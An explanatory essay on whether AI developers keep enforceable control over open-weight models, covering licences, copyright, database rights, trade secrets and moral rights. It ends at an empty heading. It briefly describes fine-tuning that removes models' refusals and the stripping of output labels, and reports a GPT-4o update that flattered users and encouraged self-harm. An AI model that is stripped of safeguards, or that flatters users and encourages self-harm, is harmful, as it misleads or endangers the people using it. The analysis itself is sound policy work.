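# Can developers keep enforceable control over AI models after handing over the weights?

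## What does a developer give up when it hands over a model's weights?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models offer them in two main ways. Some run the model on their own computers and answer requests over the internet, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Others hand over the model as a set of files that the recipient can run without the developer's help. The files contain the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Many companies now publish these files for anyone to download, and models released this way are called open-weight models.

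A developer that hands over a model's weights rarely intends to give up all control over how the model is used or modified. It often attaches a licence that forbids certain uses, and it usually trains the model before release to refuse certain requests. Residual control is any power over use or modification that the developer keeps after handing over the weights. How much remains depends partly on law and partly on engineering, and both the legal and the technical questions depend on what the weight files are.

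### Weights, fine-tuning and derivative models

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) describes weights as the formula for the billions of numerical operations that turn an input into an output. Separate software has to carry out those operations, but programmers can usually rewrite that software without much trouble, so a person who has the weights has nearly everything needed to run the model.

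Weights come from training, which starts with random numbers. The training software feeds the model an example, measures how far its output is from the right one, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text, which is expensive. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger of the two open-weight models it documents took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 240 years on a single chip. The finished weights take up 60.8 gibibytes, which a 100-megabit home connection can download in an hour and a half. The smaller model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

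Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of examples, that changes its weights and therefore its behaviour. Developers use it to teach refusals by training the model on dangerous requests paired with answers that decline to help. Someone else with the weights can use the same procedure to weaken those refusals, by training the model on similar requests paired with full answers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards, meaning the properties a developer builds in to prevent harmful use. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals by accident.

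A derivative model is one made by changing another model's weights. People can make one by fine-tuning, by merging the weights of two or more models, or by quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to shrink the file. Some people instead publish an adapter, a small file of extra weights that works only with the original model.

Derivatives have derivatives of their own. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped these family trees across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. One modest tree grew from a single IBM model, Granite 3.1, to 147 models over five generations. The site now holds more than 3 million public models, and Alibaba's Qwen family alone has over 170,000 derivatives, according to a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's own figures (凤凰网, *Hugging Face报告*, 2026).

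### The developer's machine and someone else's

Every request to a hosted model goes to a computer that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can record the request, check which account sent it, block the answer and close the account. It can also change the model for everybody at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this with OpenAI's release a few months later of the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could have taken down its own page, but not the copies. In the model card for the release, OpenAI acknowledges that once the weights are out, it can neither add protections nor revoke access.

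Hosting also leaves gaps in a developer's control. Monitoring means reading material that customers may consider confidential, and a provider that sells access to a business often sees little of what the business does with the answers. Some hosted services let customers fine-tune the model remotely. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which less than a dollar's worth of this fine-tuning produced a version of ChatGPT without its safety guardrails. But that version still ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could switch it off.

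Developers that release a model's weights can no longer monitor its deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework is a set of guidelines by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open weights itself. Developers can publish a corrected version of a model, but it helps only if the people running the old one choose to switch. They also cannot reverse the release, whereas a developer that keeps its weights closed can still release them later.

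Somebody still controls each copy of the model. Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, writes in *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es) that open weights "unbundle control". The website that distributes the files can remove them, and a company that builds a product on the model decides what data and tools the product can reach. Many users rent the model from a firm that runs it for them, and that firm can close accounts just as the original developer could. Renting is especially likely for the very largest models, since few people own the hardware to run them. A developer may be able to persuade these intermediaries to act, but the decision is theirs unless the developer has some legal power over them.

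How much control a developer gives up also depends on how it hands over the weights. In a public release they go to strangers, and the developer may never learn who most of them are. In a negotiated licence they go to one known customer, and the developer can demand audits, reports or penalties in the contract. This puts the developer in a much better position, but it still can't see what the customer is doing with the model. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) describes a court filing in which the AI company Anthropic said it had no visibility into its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, and no "kill switch". Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk and accused it of interfering in military uses of its technology. Still, a developer cannot observe a model that runs inside a customer's closed network, whatever the contract provides.

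The worst case for the developer is a leak, in which someone steals the weights or shares them without permission. The weights then spread among people who never agreed to any terms of use.

### An invented case: A, B and C

Suppose developer A publishes a model's weights under a licence that lets people change the model and share the result. The licence forbids certain uses, including producing disinformation, and requires anyone who shares a changed version to attach the same terms. A has also trained the model to refuse requests for disinformation.

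B downloads the model, fine-tunes it to remove the refusals and uploads the result to a public website without the licence. C downloads B's version and uses it to fill a network of fake news sites. C has never visited A's page and may not know that A exists.

This scenario is realistic. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences listed for models and their parents across about 320,000 pairs, and found that 15% of the pairs didn't match. The changes tended to be from restrictive licences to permissive ones. For instance, Google's licence for its Gemma models restricts how they can be used and requires that recipients of a derivative get a copy of the agreement. But when a Gemma derivative carried a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, two standard open-source licences with no such provisions. Uploaders chose these labels themselves, and some of the mismatches are probably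 careless or even legitimate. C's position is less common but not rare. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads from Hugging Face, attributes 7% of them to models at least two steps removed from an original.

### Three possible sources of control

After handing over a model's weights, a developer might still have a right that holds against everyone, including people it has never dealt with. It might have a contract, which binds those who agreed to it. Or it might have built something into the weights that makes a forbidden use difficult for anyone who tries it.

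The US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit explained how copyright differs from contract in *ProCD, Incorporated, v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling a database from over 3,000 phone directories, which it sold on disc with a search program. The consumer version came with a licence that allowed only non-commercial use, but Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and resold the listings online. The judges assumed that nobody could hold copyright in the listings. They enforced the licence against Zeidenberg anyway, because he had accepted it by using the software after having a chance to read it. But they added that a copyright is "a right against the world", whereas a contract generally affects only the parties to it. The licence would not have bound someone who found the disc on the street. Copyright would still have limited what that person could do with the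 search program, though not with the listings.

B is in roughly Zeidenberg's position if B did something that counts as accepting A's terms. C, like anyone who picks up leaked weights, is in the same position as the finder on the street. A's contract with B gives A no claim against C, so A needs a right that holds against everyone. Whether A has one depends on whether the law treats weights more like ProCD's program or more like its listings.

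A technical property of the weights would restrict both B and C without the need for a court. It has to be in the weights themselves because, as Casper and colleagues point out, anyone running the model can turn off the separate filters that developers often supply to screen inputs and outputs. Even a property of the weights cannot cover as much as a licence can. A model can learn to refuse an openly harmful request, but a phishing email may have exactly the same text as an honest one and differ only in its purpose. Developers also do not always try to make their models follow the licence terms. Henderson and Lemley report that models readily gave medical, legal and financial advice although their developers' terms prohibited it. B can also try to train out whatever A puts into the weights, so the practical aim of tamper resistance is to make that take a lot of effort.

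### What would make the control enforceable?

To enforce a right or a contract, a developer has to detect a breach, identify who is responsible, and obtain a remedy that is useful even if copies of the weights remain. With a hosted model, the developer can often do all of this on its own. It can find the request in its logs, trace the account to a customer, and stop the use by closing the account.

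In the invented case, some breaches are easier to detect than others. B fine-tunes the model on its own machine, where nobody else sees it. (This may not be a breach, depending on how A worded the licence.) B's upload is public, so A can find it and may be able to show, by comparing the weights statistically, that they descend from its own. C's use is the hardest to detect. A might come across the fake news articles, but it would have to connect them to a model, and Tse and colleagues note that users can strip out or bypass any label that a developer builds into the weights to mark the model's output.

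A also has to find the person. A may know B only by a username, and B may be in a country where A has no lawyers. The website hosting the upload may have little more than an email address for B. C could be anyone who downloaded the file or got a copy from someone else. But if C is a company with a public product, A may find it easily.

A technical safeguard avoids both of these problems because it is supposed to prevent the misuse. But it has to withstand the most capable person who attacks it. Most people who want an unrestricted model could not make one, but once B has made one and shared it, C can download it. A can lose a lawsuit against one person and still sue the next, but a safeguard that B has removed no longer restrains anyone who can find the altered copy.

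It is more reasonable to judge a legal remedy by whether it changes what people do than by whether it recalls every copy of a file. A court cannot recall a file from every computer that holds it, so if only complete recall counted, no legal right over weights would be enforceable, and neither would most copyright in music or film. If the website removes B's upload, the altered model becomes harder to find, and fewer people will come across it by chance. An order to stop or a large award of damages would matter to a business with customers and assets to lose, but much less to C if C is an anonymous person who has the file on a laptop and no plans to show it to anyone.

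## Does a developer own anything in the weights?

The judges in *ProCD* assumed that the company had no copyright in its phone listings, despite what it had spent on them. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), which Henderson and Lemley cite, the US Supreme Court held that an ordinary telephone directory lacked the small amount of creativity that copyright requires, however much work had gone into it. So the cost of training a model does not by itself give the developer any right over the weights. The weights have to qualify for an existing kind of intellectual property, and the candidates are copyright, the EU's database right, trade secrets and patents.

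### Who wrote the numbers?

US copyright requires a human author. In guidance from March 2023, the US Copyright Office said that a person must have had "creative control" over a work and "actually formed" its traditional elements. Its example was someone who asks an AI model for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user can expect a poem that mentions copyright and sounds like Shakespeare, but the model determines the rhymes and the words. The Office compared the request to instructions for a commissioned artist and concluded that the user is not the poem's author.

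Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to weights. People at the company chose the data and the training method, but nobody chose the individual values, such as the contents of matrix 5 in layer 3. Researchers who want a model to express a particular political viewpoint collect texts that express it and train the model until its answers lean that way. Henderson and Lemley think this work is at least as remote from the resulting weights as a prompt is from a finished poem. Engineers can edit a few specific behaviours directly, but the model learns most of what it does automatically.

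In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, leaving in place the Copyright Office's refusal to register purely AI-generated works (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). Stephen Thaler had applied to register a picture that he described as the work of a machine acting on its own, so the courts didn't have to decide how much human guidance would have been enough. The case is less of a problem for developers than it looks, because no developer would describe its weights that way.

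Henderson and Lemley also object that weights are functional. A weight does nothing except take part in a calculation. The US Copyright Act excludes from protection any "procedure, process, system, [or] method of operation", and courts have refused to protect the parts of a program that merely make it work.

Weights might be protected even if they are functional, because all software is functional and copyright protects software. The defendants in the cases on functionality had generally copied one element of a program, such as its interface, and written the rest themselves, whereas someone who downloads a model copies the whole file. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), a US appeals court held that copying object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, can infringe copyright even though people can't readily read it. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different, because object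 code is translated from source code that a programmer wrote, while weights have no human-written original.

The comparison with object code would help developers a good deal if a court accepted developers as authors of their weights. But Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?*, a blog post on EU law, treats functionality as the harder objection. EU law denies originality when technical function dictates a work's form. A weight has to be a number, but function doesn't dictate which number. Two training runs that start from different random values can produce models that behave much alike but have quite different weights. This weakens the functionality objection, but it doesn't help the developer much, because chance determined which set of weights resulted.

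### The best case for authorship

A developer could argue that it is the author of the weights even though it doesn't set each one by hand, just as a photographer can be the author of a photograph without placing each speck of silver on the film. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had posed him, chosen the costume and arranged the light. A developer selects the training texts and their proportions, designs the network, writes sample answers, scores the model's attempts, and repeats the process until the model has the tone and habits the developer wants. It may also train several versions and release only the one it likes best. The Wolters Kluwer post accepts that this kind of high-level control could be enough for authorship, but calls the point debatable because the outcome is often unpredictable and impossible to interpret.

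The comparison is imperfect because anyone can see the photographer's choices in the photograph. A developer's choices show in how the model behaves, but copyright in the weights would have to protect the numbers themselves. A developer that set out to make a warm, funny model can point to its influence on the model's conversation, but it would struggle to show any influence on whether a particular weight is 0.1 or 0.3. A court could still decide that influence on the model's behavior is enough, since US law requires very little creativity, but it would have to look beyond the file to what the model does when someone runs it.

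Alternatively, the developer might claim the weights as a compilation of its training data. US copyright can protect a creative selection of material even if the compiler owns none of the items. Henderson and Lemley doubt that most training sets qualify. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and filter it automatically. Taking everything available on the internet is not a creative selection. Even if the dataset qualified, its copyright would extend to the weights only if the two were substantially similar, which they rarely are.

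The developer probably does own copyright in the software it supplies for running the model, as ProCD did in its search program, but users can replace that software. Henderson and Lemley expect that users would write their own version if a developer deliberately made its format incompatible. They cite *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that Google's copying of a programming interface was fair use. A US developer's copyright therefore probably covers only the part of the release that users can replace, which weakens any licence that depends on copyright in the weights.

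### Copyright in Europe

EU copyright law protects a work if it is the author's own intellectual creation, meaning it reflects free and creative choices. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a legal guide with an EU chapter updated by lawyers at Sidley Austin on 2 September, calls copyright in weights uncertain in one place and doubtful in another. It gives the same reason as Henderson and Lemley, that computational optimisation rather than a person's choices ordinarily produces the weights. No ruling of the Court of Justice, the EU's top court, establishes copyright in weights.

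The first generative AI case to reach that court is unlikely to change this. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian operator of news sites is asserting its rights in articles used by Google's Gemini chatbot, and the judges don't need to decide whether Google has any rights in the model. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release of 3 November, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the judges to dismiss the questions about training as hypothetical and concentrate on the chatbot's answers. His advice isn't binding, and the court hasn't yet ruled.

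Unlike EU law, the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 allows copyright in a computer-generated work with no human author. It treats the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. A developer that gathered the data, paid for the chips and started the training run fits that description well, so the lack of a human author, the most damaging objection in the US and the EU, does not rule out copyright in the UK.

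The UK rule on computer-generated works doesn't guarantee protection. The weights would still have to be original and a kind of work that the Act recognises, most likely a literary work, which in UK law includes tables and computer programs. UK courts now judge originality by asking whether the work is the author's own intellectual creation, and it is hard to see how to apply that test to something that by definition has no human author. Judges have had few chances to resolve this, and the government has consulted on abolishing the rule. The Act also excludes computer-generated works from the right of integrity, so a developer that relied on this rule would gain only the economic rights.

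### The EU database right

The EU's Database Directive of 1996 gives the maker of a database the right, for 15 years, to stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of it. The maker must have invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents, but doesn't need to have been creative. The US has no such right. Like copyright, the EU right applies even to people who have no contract with the maker, so if weights qualified, A could use it against C.

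Only some spending counts as investment. In *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004), the Board, which governed British racing, had a database that included the runners in each race, and William Hill used some of this information on its betting site. The Court of Justice held that investment in obtaining data means the resources spent on finding and collecting existing materials, not on creating them. The Board had drawn up the lists of runners itself, so what it spent on doing so didn't count. A company that collected existing phone numbers, as ProCD did, would have a much stronger claim.

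Most of the money spent on training a model appears to go into creating weights that did not exist before. The Wolters Kluwer post suggests several reasons this spending might not count as creation. One is that the weights represent information already in the training data, so the developer is collecting it and putting it into another form. Another is that the weights are only numbers, and numbers already exist. That second reason would abolish the distinction between collecting data and creating it. The Court of Justice treated drawing up a football fixture list as creation, even though the list consists of existing team names and dates. A better argument, which the post takes from the legal scholar Matthias Leistner, is that expensive structuring of raw data might count as investment in presenting it.

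It is also unclear whether weights are a database at all. The directive requires a collection of independent items, arranged systematically, that a user can access individually. The Court of Justice has held that the items must be separable without losing their value. Software can look up a single weight, but that number is useless on its own. The post relies on a later case, *Verlag Esterbauer* (2015), in which a publisher took data from official topographic maps to make cycling maps. The court accepted that a map could be a database and judged the value of the data by its usefulness to whoever wanted to extract it. The post infers that weights qualify because people value them. This seems the weakest step in the argument, because a cyclist can use the location of one path, whereas people who want a model's weights want practically all of them together.

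If the argument succeeded, developers would get much of the control they want. A developer could object to a fine-tuned model that kept a substantial part of the original weights, even if its maker had never seen the licence, because the model would count as a reuse of the database. The developer might also get a fresh 15 years of protection each time it made a substantial new investment in retraining. But only people and companies based in the EU can hold the right, so Mistral, in Paris, could claim it but the American and Chinese companies behind many of the most popular open-weight models could not.

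### Trade secrets and patents

Chambers expects developers to protect weights mainly through secrecy and contract. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, information is a trade secret if it is secret, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a hosted model can easily meet all three conditions. Publication generally ends the protection, even under a licence, because information that anyone can download is no longer secret. A developer that publishes its weights can still keep its training data and methods secret, but that gives it no control over the weights.

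A confidential licence, by contrast, can keep the weights a trade secret, because everyone who receives them owes the developer a duty of confidence. Suppose A supplies a model to one bank under a contract that limits which employees can access the files and forbids the bank to pass them on. If a bank employee then gives the files to a rival company, A may have a trade-secret claim against the employee. A may also have one against the rival, even though the rival never signed a contract, if it knew or should have known where the files came from.

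Trade-secret law protects a developer much less well after a leak spreads. The developer can still sue the leaker, and may be able to stop the first few recipients if it acts quickly. But once the weights are generally available, they are no longer secret, and someone who downloads them a year later probably hasn't violated trade-secret law.

Patents bind everyone in the countries that grant them, including people who invented the same thing independently. But the European Patent Office treats machine-learning models as mathematical methods, which are not patentable in the abstract. According to Chambers, weights may form part of a patentable invention if they help solve a technical problem, for instance in a medical device or speech processing. The patent would then cover the invention the applicant described and claimed, so someone who used the same weights for an unrelated purpose might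 not infringe it. This makes patents a poor way to control a general-purpose chatbot, whose developer is usually more worried about uses such as fraud or disinformation than about a particular technical process.

### Other people's works inside the weights

Courts have started to rule on whether weights can contain copies of other people's songs and photographs. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court decided a case against OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known German writers, brought by GEMA, which represents German songwriters and music publishers. The Decoder reports in *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* that the judges compared ChatGPT's output with the originals and found them too similar to be a coincidence, given the length and complexity of the lyrics. They concluded that the model's parameters contained the lyrics, even if only as probability values, and that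 this counted as copying. Wyczik objects in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the court treated the mere possibility of reconstructing a work as infringement, without any physical copy in the model.

The same court went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the American music generator Suno, and held that Suno's models contained copies of six musical works. Conventus Law explains that, under the full judgment, a model memorises a work if its parameters take in at least part of the content as well as the general patterns. The copy doesn't have to be exact, which matters for audio models because they discard detail by design. Neither decision is settled law. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) reported that the OpenAI ruling was on appeal and that Suno could still appeal.

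A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite result. Getty Images, the photograph agency, sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that any training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). It argued instead that the weights were an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country, on the theory that making them would have infringed Getty's copyright if Stability had done it in the UK (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). The judge accepted that something intangible could be an "article" for this purpose (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she held that the weights were not an infringing copy because they did not contain or reproduce Getty's photographs. In December 2025 she gave Getty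 permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) reports that Getty was taking the case to the Court of Appeal.

These cases don't settle whether a developer owns the weights. A scan of a novel contains the novel, but scanning it doesn't make someone its author. Likewise, the Munich judges could be right that a model contains song lyrics even if the developer has no copyright in the model, and the London judge could be right that Stable Diffusion contains no photographs whether or not Stability is the author of its weights. The Munich judges stressed that OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained the models and controlled their structure, and a developer might quote this as evidence of authorship. But they were deciding whether OpenAI or its users should answer for the copying, and a company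 can be responsible for a process without having made creative choices about the result.

The German rulings could leave songwriters with more control over an open-weight model than its developer has. If a published model contains protected lyrics, anyone who copies the weights in Germany also copies the lyrics, on the Munich court's reasoning, and GEMA could object. The developer could object only if it had a right of its own.

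A developer could write a poem, train the model to memorise it, and claim that anyone who copies the weights copies the poem. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect US courts to find a copy of a work in a model only if the work is straightforward to extract, and a planted poem might pass that test. Henderson and Lemley call a similar scheme technically dubious and think a developer is unlikely to try it in court. The developer would also have to endorse the argument that copyright owners are using against AI companies. B could also try to remove the poem through further training before sharing the model.

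The table gives the likely position for weights that a developer has published, with the exception for confidential licences noted under trade secrets.

| Right | Main requirement | Likely result for weights | Does it bind strangers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright | Creative expression by a human author | Probably no protection | It would, if it existed |
| EU copyright | The author's own free and creative choices | Doubtful, with no ruling from the top court | It would, if it existed |
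| UK copyright in computer-generated works | An original work, and a person who arranged for its creation | Possible, but uncertain | It would, if it existed |
| EU database right | Substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting data | Arguable but weak, and only for makers based in the EU | It would, if it existed |
| Trade secret | Secrecy, value that comes from it, and reasonable steps to protect it | Publication generally ends it, but it can survive a confidential licence | Only those who knew or should have known of a breach |
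| Patent | A new technical invention that the applicant discloses | Unavailable for the weights alone, possible for an invention that uses them | Yes, in countries that have granted it |

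## What is the right of integrity, and why can it not be sold?

In many countries, a novelist who sells the copyright in a book can still stop the new owner from publishing a mangled version. Lawyers call this power the right of integrity. It is one of an author's moral rights, which protect the personal connection between authors and their work. "Moral rights" translates the French *droit moral* and has little to do with ethics. These rights stay with the author when someone else acquires the economic rights, such as the right to make copies or adaptations.

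A developer could claim the right of integrity in its weights only if the weights counted as a protected work, which is doubtful in most countries. Still, this right is the part of copyright law closest to what A needs against C in the invented case, because it binds people who never made a contract with the author, and the author keeps it even after selling the whole copyright.

### The right in the Berne Convention

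The Berne Convention of 1886 is the oldest international copyright treaty, and its members added moral rights to it in 1928. Article 6bis, in the current text published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, lets an author object to "any distortion, mutilation or other modification" of a work, or "other derogatory action" in relation to it. The modification or action must be harmful to the author's honour or reputation.

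The right belongs to the author, who doesn't always own the copyright. The convention doesn't define an author, so each country decides whether the author of a film is its director or the studio that paid for it. The right also covers only literary and artistic works. The convention's list of examples includes maps, sermons and choreography but not computer programs, although later treaties require countries to protect programs as literary works.

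"Other derogatory action" can mean presenting an unaltered work in a damaging way. Hansmann and Santilli (1997), in *Authors' and Artists' Moral Rights*, describe a 1986 case in Rome in which a singer known for his environmentalism stopped the company that had bought the rights to his songs from selling the cassettes with a detergent that harmed the environment. But courts have given artists little control over context. Some painters lost when they complained that the Venice Biennale had shown their work alongside conceptual art they disapproved of.

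An author can object to a change only if it harms their reputation or honour. Reputation is what other people think of the author. Honour is harder to define, and courts differ on how far the author's own feelings count.

Finally, the author has the right "even after the transfer" of the economic rights, though this does not quite make it inalienable. When countries revised the convention in 1948, the French delegation wanted it to call the right inalienable, according to a report held by the National Library of New Zealand. The delegates agreed only that the author would keep the right after assigning the copyright. Article 6bis does not forbid an author to promise not to use the right.

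The convention also lets each country choose its own remedies. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which countries can enforce against each other with trade sanctions, excludes Article 6bis. Governments have therefore had considerable freedom in how they apply the article.

### Differences between countries

None of the four countries in the table lets an author sell the right of integrity, but they differ on almost everything else.

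| Country | What the author has to show | Can the author waive the right? | How long does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | A failure to respect the work, with no separate test of honour or reputation | Not generally and in advance | Forever |
| Canada | Harm to honour or reputation, which the law presumes when someone alters a painting, sculpture or engraving | Yes | As long as the copyright |
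| UK | Distortion, mutilation or other treatment that harms honour or reputation | Yes, in signed writing | As long as the copyright |
| US | An intentional change to a work of visual art that would harm honour or reputation | Yes, in signed writing that identifies the work and the uses | The artist's life |

France has the broadest version of the right of integrity. French Business Law's translation, *Article L121-1 of the French Intellectual Property Code*, describes the author's right to respect for the work as "perpetual, inalienable and imprescriptible". Imprescriptible means that the author doesn't lose the right by failing to use it. When the author dies, the right passes to the heirs.

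The right of integrity has limits, even though it is perpetual. More than a century after Victor Hugo died in 1885, the publisher Plon brought out two sequels to *Les Misérables* by another writer, and one of Hugo's descendants sued. According to the judgment of the Cour de cassation (2007), the Paris appeal court found a violation because Hugo would not have accepted a sequel by someone else. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, overturned that decision. It held that a sequel does not in itself violate the author's moral right, according to EPFL's *Société Plon et autres v. Pierre Hugo et autres*. The heirs would have needed to show more, such as damage to the original work or confusion about who wrote the sequels.

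Canadian law is more favourable to buyers. Under the statute, reproduced by the Canadian law firm ROBIC (2017), selling the copyright doesn't by itself waive the moral rights. But if the author signs a waiver in favour of the copyright owner, anyone the owner authorises to use the work can normally rely on it too. For example, if a novelist signs a waiver for a publisher, a film company authorised by the publisher may be able to rely on it.

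The UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 is similar, but protects employees less. If an employer owns the copyright, an employee generally can't object to changes that the employer authorises. Employees who have been publicly named as the author are an exception, but even then the employer can avoid liability with a clear disclaimer.

The US refused to join the Berne Convention for more than a century, partly because of moral rights. It joined in 1989 and passed the Visual Artists Rights Act in 1990. The act covers paintings, sculptures and similar works that exist as a single object or in a signed and numbered edition of up to 200. It excludes works made for hire, which is why three sculptors failed in 1995 to protect their work in the lobby of a New York building. According to Lee (2012), the act is limited to visual art because Americans respect creative excellence. Hansmann and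 Santilli suggest the more practical reason that writers already get much of the same protection from copyright.

Monty Python, the British comedy group, sued the American network ABC in the 1970s for cutting its sketches. The BBC had licensed the programmes for sale abroad, but it had no right to make such cuts and so couldn't pass that right on. ABC's version therefore infringed the group's copyright. As this case shows, an author who keeps the right to adapt a work can stop most alterations without relying on moral rights. The right of integrity makes the most difference when the author has sold the right to adapt the work or has given people permission to change it, as developers of open-weight models usually do.

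### Ribbons on a sculpture

The artist Michael Snow made a sculpture of 60 geese in flight for the Eaton Centre, a Toronto shopping mall, which paid for it and hung it from the ceiling. In 1982 the mall tied red ribbons around the geese's necks for Christmas. Snow complained, but the mall had already spent a large sum on a campaign built around the ribboned goose, and its managers thought he was being too sensitive, according to the Cambridge research centre CIPIL. He went to court under a section of the Canadian Copyright Act that closely followed the Berne Convention.

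In the Ontario High Court of Justice's *Snow v. The Eaton Centre Ltd. et al* (1982), Snow compared the ribbons to "dangling earrings from the Venus de Milo". Three art experts supported him. Another artist, on the mall's side, called the display a "joyful Christmas statement" and thought no less of Snow. The mall argued that the court should treat his claim like one for libel, but the judge disagreed, saying that harm to honour or reputation involves some subjective judgment by the author, "so long as it is reasonably arrived at". The judge found Snow's concern reasonable and gave the mall until 9 a.m. on Monday to remove the ribbons.

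Owning the sculpture did not entitle the mall to decorate the geese. The case was otherwise easy. The mall accepted that the sculpture was a protected work, that Snow was its author and that he had never agreed to alterations, and the judge was ruling on an urgent application rather than after a full trial. Canadian courts have since become stricter about evidence. In 1995 a novelist lost his claim over an altered extract from his book, printed by a rival of his publisher, because he had no objective proof of harm to his honour or reputation.

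### A colour version of a black-and-white film

John Huston directed *The Asphalt Jungle* for MGM in 1950. His contract gave MGM the copyright and said that he would have no claim to authorship or moral rights, according to Quimbee's *Huston v. Société Turner Entertainment*. Turner Entertainment later acquired the film, made a colour version and licensed it to a French television channel, La Cinq. Huston opposed colourisation until his death in 1987. In 1988 his children and his co-writer on the screenplay, Ben Maddow, sued in Paris to stop the broadcast.

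In November 1988 the court ruled that Turner owned the film but not the artistic rights, and barred La Cinq from showing it (Los Angeles Times, 1988). An appeal court reversed the ruling because it thought American law governed the case. *Authors and Exploitations in International Private Law* explains that under American law the author of a film is normally the studio. Huston would therefore have had no moral right for his children to inherit.

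In May 1991 the Cour de cassation decided that French law determined who could claim the right in France. Huston was an author because he had created the film, whatever his contract said. The court decided only who could bring the claim, though some accounts treat this as the final victory. *French High Court Remands Huston Colorization Case* (Geller, 1991) describes the result more accurately in its title. The case then went to the appeal court in Versailles, which ruled for Huston's heirs and Maddow in December 1994.

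Turner argued that the colour version was an adaptation and that the black-and-white original was still intact. According to the law firm Dandi Media, the Versailles judges called it a modification because it added something that was not part of the director's conception. Colour film had been available in 1950, so the black and white was a deliberate choice. It made no difference that a modern audience might prefer colour. The damages were 600,000 francs, according to Caslon's *colorizations and circuses*.

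The Huston case goes further than Snow's because Turner had changed a copy, and anyone who wanted the original film could still watch it. Snow's flock of geese was the only one, so the ribbons changed what everybody saw.

The right of integrity binds even people who have no contract with the author, but only in countries that recognise it. The French ruling did not stop Turner from selling the colour version elsewhere. The son of another Hollywood director, Fred Zinnemann, won a similar case in Italy in 2005, and the court ordered the television station to destroy its colourised copies of *The Seventh Cross*. Caslon notes that American stations could still legally broadcast the colourised version.

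### Reasons for keeping the right with the author

The traditional justification, and the one closest to the French statute, is that a work expresses its author's personality. Someone can buy every copy of a novel and its copyright without becoming its author. That is a good reason not to let anyone else hold the right. It is less clear why the author should be unable to agree to changes, since people can consent to surgery or sell an interview about their private lives.

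A second reason is that authors often have little bargaining power. Huston, like most American directors of his time, had given up his claims as a condition of getting work, according to Caslon. If France had enforced such waivers, studios would have put one in every contract, and only directors famous enough to refuse would have kept the right. However, a studio that can't be sure of its freedom to edit may pay less. The argument also hardly applies to a large AI company, which writes the licence itself and offers it to the public on a take-it-or-leave-it basis.

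Hansmann and Santilli give an economic reason: damage to one of an artist's works can reduce the value of the others. The French painter Bernard Buffet decorated a refrigerator for a charity auction, and the buyer cut it into six panels to sell separately. Each panel was valuable mainly because of Buffet's better work. If other owners did the same, his reputation would suffer and the paintings he had yet to sell would be worth less. They compare an artist's works to the branches of a franchise, where a branch that saves money by serving bad food hurts the others. A franchisor can prevent this with a contract, but an artist has no contract with someone who buys a painting third-hand.

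Much of this harm may fall on other people. Suppose an elderly artist has sold nearly all of their work and needs money. A disreputable company offers to pay for permission to repaint a famous mobile in its corporate colours. The artist has little left to lose, but the museums and collectors who own the other works could be harmed. This is a reason to stop even a willing artist from making the deal. Hansmann and Santilli considered letting the other owners sue as well, but thought it would encourage nuisance lawsuits, so the artist has to protect the owners' interests, though imperfectly.

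Their example resembles what happened to the American sculptor Alexander Calder. A collector gave one of his black-and-white mobiles to Pittsburgh's airport, which repainted it in the county's green and gold and soldered the parts so that they couldn't move. Calder tried for the last 18 years of his life to have it restored, but failed.

The economic argument also explains why inventors don't have a right of integrity. People who buy a radio don't care what else Marconi invented, so a bad radio does little harm to his other inventions.

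### Selling a right and waiving it

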